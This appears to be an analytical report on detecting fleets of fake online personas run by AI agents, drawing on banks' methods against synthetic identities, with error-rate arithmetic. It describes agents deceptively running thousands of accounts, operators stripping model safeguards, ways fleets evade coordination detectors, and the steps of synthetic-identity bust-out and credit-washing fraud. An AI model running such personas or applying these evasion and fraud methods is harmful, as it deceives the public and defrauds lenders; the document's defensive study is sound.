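# Detecting fleets of fake online personas run by AI agents: what bank methods against synthetic identities can and cannot do

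## AI-run persona fleets and how a detector is scored

An online persona is an invented person presented through one or more accounts on social media or another internet service. A fleet is a set of personas that one operator controls and uses toward a shared aim. Governments, political campaigns and private firms have run fleets for many years, usually to make an opinion look more popular than it is. Fleets used to need people to open the accounts, write the posts and keep each invented biography consistent. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian company whose staff ran Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election.

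AI agents can now do much of that work. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. An agent running a persona might read the replies to yesterday's post, write an answer, publish it and check whether anybody responded. A script that publishes prepared text at fixed hours is not an agent because it has no such loop. Software around the model turns its output into clicks and keystrokes, so that the agent can use an ordinary app, and stores a memory, which helps keep the persona consistent from week to week.

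### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 18 September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that state-backed groups and private firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the operators built their agents on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Hundreds of agents opened networks of accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating the message. Intelligence agencies and outside security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli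 firms.

Because the operators ran open-weight models on their own machines, no model provider could notice the misuse, and detecting the personas falls largely to the platforms where they appear. Adelson (2026), in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially disturbing and dangerous"), a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site Ynet, explains that the operators also stripped out the models' safeguards, and that no technology company can switch the models off. Influence operators use closed models too, but the company running a closed model has a chance to notice such use and end it. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that it had banned. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for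 their influence campaigns.

In one of the Israeli cases, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to post about the coming Israeli elections. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them over to the agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents left comments to raise engagement, which Sellek said had little success. He denied that the company runs influence campaigns and told the *Times* that the work "was conducted for defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models and to get better at detecting such misuse.

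That explanation may be true, but it matters little for detection, since a platform would have seen the same thousand accounts leaving the same comments either way. How the accounts were obtained matters more. US officials described agents that opened their own accounts, whereas The Jerusalem Post reported that IntelEye bought them. A bought account has already passed the platform's sign-up checks and may carry a history that somebody else created, so a detector that looks only at new registrations would have missed it. It is also unclear why nine in ten accounts did not work. The seller may have delivered unusable accounts, or platforms may have closed them, and only closure by platforms would count as a success for detection.

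Three weeks earlier, in late August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) had announced a larger number. It said its safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Of these, 200, or about one in a thousand, had posted about American data centres. They claimed that the centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and some shared AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners growing rich. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) noted that at least two of the images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, which supports the link to China. X did not say what the rest of the accounts were posting.

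Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, looked for the 200 accounts by searching Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. X's announcement of the find drew 3.2 million views. Each account he identified had posted two or three times before X suspended it, which suggests that X's detector worked quickly, at least on the accounts he could find. However, the episode is weak evidence about AI agents. The term "bot farm" implies some automation, but software much older than AI agents can post a link and a cartoon.

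Sources disagree about how common agent-run fleets are. Meta wrote in August 2026 that AI now sits inside automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with minimal human intervention, and called this a "technically significant development". By contrast, *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks influence operations, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company concluded that the operators were probably using AI to write better rather than to write more, and were not widely using agents to create accounts. Those counts are hard to reconcile with a single farm of 200,000. Part of the gap may exist because X sees every registration, including accounts that never post, while an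 outside analyst sees mainly active accounts. The safest reading is that agent-run fleets exist but are not yet the usual way of working.

The more alarming descriptions are partly forecasts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect that a single adversary will be able to run thousands of AI personas. They define a "malicious AI swarm" as a fleet whose agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue common goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. The September campaigns needed minimal oversight and worked across several platforms, if the officials described them correctly. The data-centre accounts that Linvill found were not persistent, since they lasted only two or three posts. A large fleet also does not guarantee influence.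 Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content in 2016, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta also considers the newer campaigns' effect on public opinion an open question.

### Three questions about an account

News reports tend to use "bot", "fake account" and "inauthentic account" interchangeably, which confuses three separate questions: whether the account is automated, whether the person is invented, and whether several accounts have one controller. Every combination of answers is possible, and many are innocent.

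| Account | Automated? | Invented person? | Controller shared with other accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real user whose AI assistant posts in her name | Yes | No | No |
| A humorist writing as a made-up duke | No | Yes | No |
| The branch accounts of a shop chain, written at head office | No | No | Yes |
| A Russian employee's American personas in 2016 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fleet of personas run by AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

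In computer security, a sybil is one of many identities that a single party controls but presents as separate parties. The employee's personas are sybils, and they would still be sybils if the employee had used real people's names and photographs instead of making them up. The shop's branches are not sybils, because nobody is meant to think they are independent of each other.

Most of the political harm comes from hidden common control. People reasonably give more weight to an opinion that many others seem to have reached separately, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that a fleet exploits this by faking agreement among personas that only look independent. Automation makes the deception easier but is a poor sign of it, since an honest user may rely on an AI tool to write in a foreign language or to save time, which Schroeder and colleagues count among the possible benefits.

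Each question also needs different evidence. Machine-like timing or phrasing can help show whether an account is automated, and a search of outside records can help show whether the person is invented. A phone number or device shared by fifty accounts can suggest common control, though a family or an internet café may share one too. A tool that detects AI-written text therefore cannot distinguish an agent-run fleet from a thousand honest people using the same writing assistant. Real people who take up a cause on the same afternoon can also look like a fleet, and Schroeder and colleagues list distinguishing malicious coordination from such bursts of grassroots activity among the unsolved problems.

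Banks had to ask whether a person was invented and who controlled an account long before anyone asked the same about AI-run accounts. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often built from real and made-up details, such as a genuine identity number with a false name. Its maker uses it to get credit or some other gain.

A synthetic identity closely resembles a fake online persona. In both cases, an institution deals remotely with someone it has never met and has to work out whether that person exists and whether other applicants are the same person. There may also be no victim to report the fraud, because no real person's whole identity has been used. Banks respond by checking official records, linking applications that share details, and monitoring each account's activity over its life. None of these methods requires the bank to know whether a human or a program filled in the form,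 which is much of their appeal now that programs fill in forms so well.

### Four measures of error

Any such method misses some fabricated accounts and flags some genuine ones. Four numbers measure how often these mistakes happen. To define them, suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are fabricated, and a detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
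| Fabricated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a platform's accounts that are fabricated, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. It does not depend on the detector. Recall is the share of fabricated accounts that the detector catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fabricated, here 45 out of 64, or about 70%.

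The false-positive rate, 2% in the example, is the chance that the detector flags a genuine user's account. People often confuse it with the share of flagged accounts that are genuine, which is 30%. A moderator deciding whether to close a flagged account needs the 30% figure.

Precision depends on the base rate, as the formula makes plain:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

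With the numbers above, this is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.019), or 0.70. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts are fabricated, the same detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 genuine accounts. Precision drops to 31%, so more than two in three flagged accounts belong to real people. On a platform with millions of users, this effect largely determines what a detector can safely do.

Most detectors give each account a score, and the platform can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing the score above which it acts. In the original example, a lower threshold might catch 48 of the 50 fabricated accounts but flag 95 of the 950 genuine ones. Recall would rise to 96% and the false-positive rate to 10%, while precision would fall to 34%. The platform would catch three more fabricated accounts and wrongly flag 76 more genuine ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what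 follows a flag, since a request to confirm a phone number does less damage than a permanent ban. A recall figure is therefore nearly useless without its false-positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector sorts correctly, is also nearly useless, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate in this example.

The 200,000 in X's announcement is a count of flagged accounts, like the 64 in the example. Calculating precision would require knowing how many of those accounts really were fabricated, and X named none that outsiders could check. Recall depends on how many fabricated accounts X missed, which X itself probably cannot know. IntelEye's fleet is unusual because its operator knows which accounts belong to it. A platform could calculate its recall for that one fleet by comparing the roughly 1,000 working accounts with its own record of suspensions.

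Even then the result might not carry over to the next operator, because fabricated accounts arrive in batches. Suppose 45 of the 50 in the example belong to one fleet that registered through a single phone-number supplier, and the other five belong to five separate operators. A detector that recognised only that supplier would score 90% recall but would have found just one of the six operators.

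## How banks detect synthetic identities, and how often they err

### From an invented name to a bust-out

A synthetic identity in the United States usually begins with a Social Security number. The Social Security Administration (SSA) created these nine-digit numbers to track people's earnings, but banks and government agencies now also use them to tell people apart. Anyone who knows a number can pair it with a different name. The US Federal Reserve's white paper *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how a fraudster uses such a number to create a fake bank customer.

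Suppose a fraudster invents a 40-year-old named Martin Hale. She buys a stolen Social Security number, which according to the credit bureau Experian can cost as little as a dollar. The most useful numbers belong to children, elderly people and homeless people, who seldom look at their credit records. She adds a birth date, a phone number and an address where she can collect post, and applies for a credit card in Hale's name. The bank sends an inquiry to a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. The bureau has no record of Hale, so the bank turns him down. But the inquiry leads the bureau to open a file in his name, which the next lender will find. She keeps applying until a lender approves him.

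"Piggybacking" builds a good credit record faster than a first card with a small limit does. A cardholder can usually add an authorised user, a second person who may spend on the account, and in many cases that person's credit file then shows the account's history. If a stranger with ten years of punctual payments adds Hale to a card, Hale's file may soon show those payments too.

For months, sometimes years, the fraudster makes small purchases in Hale's name and pays for them on time. Hale's card is now a sleeper account. Lenders raise his limit, and one may send him a pre-approved offer because its marketing software selects people with high credit scores.

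In the bust-out that follows, she spends every credit line to its limit and disappears. A bad payment can double the proceeds. If Hale owes $20,000 on a card, she pays it off from an invalid bank account, spends the restored $20,000 before the payment bounces, and leaves a debt of $40,000. She may also report that Hale was a victim of identity theft, hoping the bank will reverse the charges and reopen the credit line.

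Lenders lost about $15,000 on the average synthetic identity in 2016, according to an industry estimate that the Federal Reserve cites, so a serious operator needs many of them. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring with more than 7,000 synthetic identities and more than 25,000 credit cards. The ring set up dozens of sham companies with card terminals, where it could charge its own cards, and confirmed losses exceeded $200 million. It resembled a fleet of online personas in everything but purpose, and it operated years before AI agents existed. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection, argues in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) that one person with AI-generated identities and a form-filling agent can now do what used to take a ring of ten.

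### Asking the agency that issued the number

The most direct test is to ask the SSA whether the number belongs to Martin Hale. This used to take several days because the SSA required the number holder's consent on paper. Its electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service (eCBSV) opened in June 2020 and responds in about a third of a second. *Social Security Administration* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, explains the procedure. The applicant signs a consent form, usually on screen. The bank, or a company acting for it, sends the SSA the applicant's name, birth date and number. The SSA compares them with its records and returns "yes" if all three match and "no" otherwise. It also warns if the number's holder has died.

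Hale should fail the check, because his number belongs to a child with another name and birth date. A thief who has copied a real person's name, number and birth date will pass, and the SSA warns that a match does not prove who the applicant is. The check should catch most synthetic identities like Hale's but very few stolen ones.

Genuine applicants fail as well. Eckerle (2023), in *When Failing an eCBSV Verification Isn't Indicative of Risk*, estimated how many. Eckerle is head of analytics at SentiLink, a company that passes banks' requests to eCBSV and also sells a competing fraud score. The SSA put the failure rate at 7.7% in June 2023, and SentiLink believed that 41% of failures were fraud. For 10,000 requests, that gives:

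| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9,230 |
| "No", fraud in SentiLink's judgement | 316 |
| "No", not fraud in SentiLink's judgement | 454 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Precision is 316 out of 770, or 41%, so a bank that rejected everyone with a "no" would turn away more honest applicants than fraudsters. About 4.5% of all requests are false alarms, though this may be a slight overestimate, because Eckerle describes 46% of the failures as harmless near-matches and leaves another 13% unexplained. If that 13% were all fraud, precision would be 54% and false alarms would be 3.5% of requests.

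SentiLink has a commercial interest in making a bare "no" from eCBSV look unreliable, and it used the score it sells to decide which failures were fraud. Eckerle offers one outside check on those decisions. Among applicants whom the score had cleared, those who failed eCBSV defaulted slightly less often than those who passed. This would be reassuring for most kinds of fraud, but it is weak evidence against synthetic identities because Eckerle followed the accounts for only their first twelve months, and fraudsters can make payments on a sleeper account on time for longer than that.

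SentiLink had published two earlier sets of figures, in SentiLink's *eCBSV Q1 2021 Insights* (2021) and in a post by its head of public policy, Kratovil (2021), in *30 million and counting*. Here they are on the same scale:

| Period | "No" answers per 10,000 | Fraud | Not fraud | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 25% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 670 | 208 | 462 | 31% |
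| June 2023 | 770 | 316 | 454 | 41% |

False alarms rose only a little while the number of frauds more than doubled, though the rows come from somewhat different groups of lenders. Kratovil explains that some lenders still checked every applicant, but others had begun to check only applications that already looked suspicious. This raised the base rate of fraud among the people checked, which raised precision without any improvement in the check itself.

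A bank that checked every applicant would have a precision well below 41%. SentiLink's *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025* puts synthetic identities at 0.58% of applications, or 58 in 10,000. Suppose all 58 fail the check. If genuine applicants fail at the 2023 rate of about 4.7%, another 466 people also fail. Precision is then 11%, and eight out of nine people who fail are genuine applicants.

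Most of these people have an ordinary explanation, such as a marriage or a mistyped digit. Eckerle lists maiden names, larger typing errors, and foreign names whose parts the applicant or the bank has put in the wrong order. Nicknames cause few failures. When the surname, birth date and number all matched exactly, 99% of applicants passed regardless of the first name they gave. Surname changes cause more failures because people are slow to report them. In SentiLink's small online survey (244 responses), 60% of the women who had changed their name with the SSA after marrying did so within 30 days. Of those who changed their name after a divorce, 29% took at least a year to tell the SSA or had not yet done so.

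Ten of the 16 firms GAO interviewed also said that a yes-or-no answer limited the service's usefulness, since a "no" might mean fraud, a typing error or an alias. One firm restricted its use of eCBSV for fear of refusing legitimate customers. Five firms objected that they did not know how the SSA defined a match, which made it hard to justify their decisions to bank examiners. SSA officials resisted giving more detail. The system tolerates some common typing errors, and they feared that fraudsters who knew which ones could get false details accepted. They also worried about revealing personal data, because the SSA does not itself confirm that the person giving consent holds the number.

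The SSA has since changed its mind, so descriptions of eCBSV as a bare yes-or-no service are out of date. According to the Social Security Administration's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, a "no" has specified which element failed since 31 May 2025. Kratovil (2025), in *eCBSV is Giving Us More Data*, expects this to help separate harmless typos from suspicious applications. It probably does, because a newly married woman should fail on her name alone, whereas Hale, using his child's number, should fail on both name and birth date. But an immigrant whose name and date of birth both follow another country's conventions might also fail on both, and would look like Hale.

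Outsiders cannot tell whether precision has improved. The new user agreement forbids banks and service providers to publish any analysis of the results, so SentiLink could not now repeat Eckerle's study. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)*, filed in 2026, reports 58 million verifications in fiscal year 2024 but gives no failure rate. At the 2023 rates, about 2.6 million of those would have been false alarms. In December 2025 the SSA gave GAO performance measures for the service. The targets GAO lists cover uptime, response time, incident handling and enrolment, but not wrong answers. The user agreement also bars banks from telling applicants which element failed, so someone whose birth date the SSA has recorded wrongly may be denied a loan without learning what to correct.

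The SSA inspector general's August 2026 audit, *Numident Verification Systems*, shows how a government database can fail to recognise a real person. It examined systems that match reports from prisons, employers and state death registers to the agency's master file, but did not cover eCBSV. Over five years, four of these systems failed to match 1.3 billion of 13.9 billion transactions, or 9%. The auditors picked 30 unmatched reports and found that better rules could have matched all of them. In some, the first name and surname were swapped, or half of a double surname was missing. One system could not match any surname of exactly seven letters. Staff had known about this defect since 2015, but the SSA had still not fixed it in August 2025.

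Those 30 reports were far from typical. The auditors also had the SSA run 300 unmatched wage reports through a more tolerant program, and only seven matched. Four of the seven were among the ten reports that the auditors had picked themselves. It is also unclear which of the faults, if any, affect eCBSV. SSA officials told GAO in 2024 that the agency used the same matching logic across more than 3,500 data exchanges, but the inspector general found that the rules differed between systems and that staff could not explain most of the differences.

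### Linking applications that share details

A record check examines one application at a time, so it would have to catch the ring's 7,000 identities one by one. With linkage, a bank compares each new application with earlier ones and connects any that share a Social Security number, address, phone number, device or internet address. One shared detail may mean nothing, but a ring tends to show up as a dense cluster, because its operator has to receive thousands of cards and phone calls somewhere and reusing an address is cheaper than renting a new one. The Federal Reserve's list of warning signs includes addresses near large international airports and shipping areas.

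Some links are much stronger evidence than others. The SSA issues each number to one person, so three different names on one number are suspicious. A shared address is weaker evidence, because three names may be a family and thirty may be a student residence. Piggybacking also creates links between identities. Authorised users are usually relatives of the cardholder, so the Federal Reserve advises lenders to look for people with no surname or city in common who appear as authorised users on several accounts. Dozens of authorised users on one card may be synthetic identities used to make each other look legitimate.

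A single bank sees only its own applicants. If a fraudster uses the same phone number once at each of forty banks, no bank can detect the reuse from its own records. Credit bureaus are better placed to detect it because lenders across the country send them inquiries and repayment records. Some fraud-detection companies also run shared databases that their clients contribute to.

The Federal Reserve gives no error rates for these signs. Linkage is the hardest of the methods to score because its recall depends heavily on whether the bank counts operators or identities, but some misses are predictable. The fraud-scoring company ID Analytics found that only about half of synthetic identities applied through digital channels, and the rest left no device or internet address to compare. Applicants who do apply online can hide these details. SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud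 in 2026* (2026) describes attackers whose residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary households' connections, were missing from the major commercial detection lists. Those attackers were using stolen identities, but an operator of synthetic ones could rent the same connections.

### Reading the history of an account

Even if Hale shares no details with anybody, his history is odd. He is 40, but his credit file is only six months old. Most people his age first borrowed, rented or insured something years ago. The Federal Reserve uses this mismatch to illustrate what is now called a lifecycle signature, a pattern over an account's life that marks it as fabricated. The first record of a synthetic identity also tends to be at a credit bureau, whereas a real person usually appears earlier, in a birth record or a driving licence application.

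Social Security numbers used to make synthetic identities easier for lenders to detect. Until 2011, the first three digits showed where the SSA had issued the number, and the remaining digits followed a predictable order over time, so a child's number would have looked wrong on a 40-year-old man. The SSA then began assigning numbers at random. The data company LexisNexis found that the number of identities first reported by a credit bureau rose by 800% in 2015, while the total number of new identities in the country stayed roughly level. The Federal Reserve considers this a possible sign of more synthetic identities.

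TransUnion has since looked for missing records outside the credit file. Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data* summarises research the company released in 2025. Synthetic identities often had no known relatives, registered vehicle, or voter or property record. Nearly all also had no bankruptcies, but that does little to identify them because most real people have none either. TransUnion's head of fraud, Steve Yin, called such traits "not a definitive solution".

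In 2019 the Federal Reserve reported an ID Analytics test in which fraud models built to predict ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of probable synthetic applicants, a recall of 5% to 15%. These older models were designed to detect the hurried behaviour of identity thieves, who must act before the victim notices strange charges. The operator of a synthetic identity has no victim watching the account and can take years. The figure is weak evidence about models built to detect synthetic identities, such as the one TransUnion launched in 2021. It also depends on ID Analytics' own list of suspects, which no doubt contained some real people and omitted the best fakes.

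Biometric Update reports a similar, later figure from TransUnion: about 80% of financial-services customers whose debts the lender had written off had a high synthetic-identity score, although they had passed a standard identity check. The 80% probably comes from a narrower group of customers, because it cannot describe bad debt in general. TransUnion also estimates that only 0.19% of US card, car-loan and personal-loan accounts carry a high synthetic risk. If those accounts made up 80% of all write-offs, lenders would be writing off fewer than one account in 400, which is far fewer than they actually do.

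A synthetic account is hard to detect while its holder behaves like a normal customer. The Federal Reserve reported in 2019, again from TransUnion's data, that lenders had written off less than 30% of suspected synthetic accounts, and inferred that the rest were being paid normally for the time being. That inference is reasonable for sleeper accounts, but the accounts not written off must also include those of people whom TransUnion wrongly suspected, who would keep paying normally indefinitely. Some may also belong to what SentiLink calls first-party synthetics, real people who use their own name with a false number, often to hide a bankruptcy, and who may fully intend to repay.

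TransUnion did not update that share in its 2026 report, but it estimates how much credit suspected synthetic identities could draw on. The total rose from $2.0 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, then fell to $2.6 billion at the end of 2025. So a large stock of accounts has yet to bust out. TransUnion suggests that fraudsters may be moving to less prepared industries, such as education and healthcare. The total could equally have fallen because fraudsters learned to avoid TransUnion's model, since the total excludes synthetic identities that the model misses.

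The 0.19% estimate is lower than SentiLink's 0.58%, but the two are not directly comparable because SentiLink counts applications, including those that lenders later refuse, while TransUnion counts accounts. Biometric Update reports that 85.6% of the model's fraud predictions are correct. If that precision applies to the accounts behind the 0.19%, the model flags 190 of every 100,000 accounts, of which about 163 are synthetic and 27 belong to real people. The false-positive rate would then be roughly 0.03%, compared with nearly 5% for a "no" from eCBSV.

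A high threshold could produce such a low rate while reducing recall, for which TransUnion gives no figure. Biometric Update also doesn't explain how TransUnion determined which predictions were correct. The people behind the other 14.4% of predictions face extra authentication, and sometimes a manual review, before the lender decides.

### Whom the methods wrongly flag

Banks repeatedly flag the same kinds of people by mistake. An engineer who moved to the United States from Mexico at 38, for example, can look like Martin Hale on paper. She has two surnames, but her bank's form has room for only one. The SSA issued her Social Security number after 2011, which is on the Federal Reserve's list of warning signs. Her credit file is a few months old. She has no relatives in the public records and, because she is not a citizen, no voter registration. She may also have a secured card, backed by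 her own deposit, which is on the Federal Reserve's list too, although newcomers to credit often can't get any other kind.

The Federal Reserve warns that judging customers by the length of their credit history alone can unfairly exclude immigrants and people who recently gained access to credit after poverty or prison. It recommends combining many signs, which works for most customers because a real 40-year-old with one odd detail rarely has five. It works less well for the engineer, whose five odd details all have one cause. A model that treats them as five separate pieces of evidence will wrongly rate the engineer as very likely to be fake. A low average false-positive rate can therefore hide a much higher one among recent immigrants. In 2021, SentiLink told lenders with more immigrant customers to expect more failed eCBSV checks.

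The record check can also clear applicants whose history makes them look suspicious. Kratovil describes one who had a long record under a taxpayer number, which the tax authority issues to people without a Social Security number. This person then applied with what seemed to be a newly issued Social Security number, and so looked like someone with no history. Another applicant, apparently an international student, had left so few traces online that SentiLink's analysts could not tell whether the number was genuine, stolen or invented. A "yes" from eCBSV resolved both cases, and SentiLink says that both applicants got their accounts. SentiLink also tried eCBSV on 100 records with short histories, typing errors or missing details, and the service verified 87. The test was small and the records were hand-picked, but the result suggests that a "yes" from eCBSV helps newcomers more than a "no"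 helps banks.

By contrast, someone who has changed her name, such as a divorced woman of 50, may fail the record check but still have three decades of credit history, former addresses and perhaps a car. A bank that considers both kinds of evidence should clear her quickly, but one that treats the failed check as final will not.

### Losses that banks book as bad debt

These error rates depend on someone knowing which accounts were synthetic, and often nobody does. After the bust-out, Hale looks like a customer who borrowed too much and stopped answering the phone. The bank may realise he was invented only when its collections staff can find no such person, and investigating further may cost more than it is worth. The Federal Reserve says banks often record the loss as a credit loss, the category for real customers who could not pay.

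The mistake corrupts the next detector's training data, where Hale will appear as a genuine borrower in difficulty. It also distorts the measurement of detectors already in use. Suppose a bank suffers 100 synthetic bust-outs and labels 40 of them as fraud. Its detector had flagged 36 of those 40 and 20 of the other 60. The bank will calculate a recall of 90%, when the true figure is 56%. It will also count the 20 as false alarms, and may raise the threshold to avoid them. The labelled cases are presumably the clumsier ones, so the bank ends up with a detector that is good at catching clumsy fraud and a recall figure that overstates how well it catches fraud in general.

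A bank that labels Hale's account as fraud can search for other accounts with the same number or address, and may find the rest of the ring. If it records the loss as bad debt instead, it has no reason to look. Credit bureaus delete the unpaid debt from Hale's file after seven years, and the fraudster can then use the identity again.

In "credit washing", a borrower falsely reports identity theft so that a real debt disappears from the credit file. TransUnion found that by the end of 2025, lenders and consumers had together had more than $31 billion of written-off debt suppressed from US credit reports through identity theft claims, 28% more than a year before. Many of those claims are honest, since real victims use the same procedure. Consumers requested $2.2 billion of the suppressions, up from $923 million. A false claim made for a synthetic identity adds a second error to the records,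 which already listed it as a real customer who defaulted and now list it as a victim of identity theft.

Estimates of total losses reflect this confusion. GAO reports that banks filed about 3,000 suspicious activity reports involving synthetic identities for 2021, worth $182 million, and says this is probably an underestimate because banks record so many cases as credit losses. For 2020, GAO cites an estimate of $20 billion. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives $1.8 billion for the same year, from a study by Datos Insights and the identity-checking company Mitek. That study counts only unsecured credit in the United States, which explains part of the elevenfold difference but leaves much of it unexplained.

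## The main views on what carries over to online accounts

A bank can ask a government agency about an applicant, and it eventually discovers at least some of the fakes it missed because it loses money on them. Most social media platforms lack both advantages. A platform that asks only for an email address and a phone number has no agency to check with, and it may never notice a persona it missed. People who study influence operations therefore disagree about how well the banks' methods will work on online accounts. Some expect them to work well, while others think AI will make them ineffective. Some would rather check people at sign-up, some object to linking accounts at all, and some doubt that fleets do enough harm to justify much intrusion. Several people hold more than one of these views.

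### The case that the old signals still work

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes this case based on its own removals of what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". Every such network it described had used generative AI in some way, from profile pictures to automated video. Meta says it found them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. These methods closely resemble the banks' account monitoring and linkage, but Meta lists no equivalent of checking an identity with the Social Security Administration.

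The argument does not depend on how well the personas write, because an operator whose language model gives each persona a distinct voice still has to open the accounts, connect them to the internet from somewhere, and steer them all towards one goal. The platform observes much of this. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* lists internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts as evidence available to platforms but not to outside researchers. An operator can hide any one of these, but Meta claims that hiding all of them is difficult, even with AI. Meta also expects human and organisational bottlenecks to slow the automation of influence operations, as they do in ordinary companies.

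Meta can describe only the networks it caught, so its report isn't evidence that it catches most networks. It could truthfully have written the same sentence about how it found them if it had caught only one in twenty. Two Six Technologies offers some outside support. It found that Russian and Chinese operators now make their accounts behave more like people to avoid bot detection, and says its own models still identify such accounts with high confidence. But it can't count the accounts its models miss either.

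Meta had not yet seen agents used extensively at scale, and it called the defenders' advantage real but "likely not indefinite". Its report mainly covers the first half of 2026, and the news of agents that opened their own accounts came a few weeks later. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, called those campaigns crude. However, intelligence agencies helped catch them, and an agency can intercept communications that no platform sees.

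### The case that AI removes them

Schroeder and colleagues start from the way detectors of coordinated behaviour compare accounts and look for similarities too great to be chance. Two strangers posting the same obscure link within a minute of each other may be a coincidence, but forty accounts doing it every day for a month are almost certainly not independent. This method worked well on older fleets because copying a post took much less effort than writing a new one. AI makes it easy to write new posts and can give each persona its own face, slang and posting rhythm, so accounts with a common purpose no longer look similar.

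They expect other changes to make matters worse. Agents could study a community before joining it, test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. They could also stay for years without getting bored. A persona that has spent two years discussing gardening with real people would have the kind of history that reassures a bank.

The first defence Schroeder and colleagues propose is still a detector, which would monitor live traffic for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns". Unlike the method they call obsolete, which matches posts, it would look for accounts that keep appearing in the same arguments, or whose opinions drift in the same direction at the same time. A fleet with a shared aim must show some pattern of this kind, or the aim would have no effect on what its accounts do. Real protest movements show such patterns too, and attackers are expected to train their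 fleets to imitate them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim to make fleets more expensive and easier to discover, and do not promise to stop them all.

Schroeder and colleagues would not leave detection to the platforms, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures on which advertising revenue depends, and users can't leave a platform over bots they don't recognise. They want public audits of the detectors and an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Such outside checks would help with the weakness in Meta's case, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments might use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

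In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that manipulation by AI agents is "fundamentally difficult to detect" because of four properties. Readers cannot distinguish the agents' posts from human writing. The change in opinion can outlast the agents. The same fleet has different effects on different topics, so a detection threshold set for one community may fail in another. The operator can adjust the number, timing and tone of the agents until each account looks normal.

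Their evidence comes from a simulation in which 200 copies of a language model played Reddit users, each with an initial opinion and a tendency to change it taken from a real user's history. Another 80 agents argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. The table shows the share of simulated users who ended up agreeing with those agents.

| Topic and the agents' position | Without agents | With 80 agents |
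|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

When the agents left the abortion debate after 10 rounds, their influence had almost disappeared by the end, but opposition stayed 5.5 percentage points higher when they left after 30 rounds.

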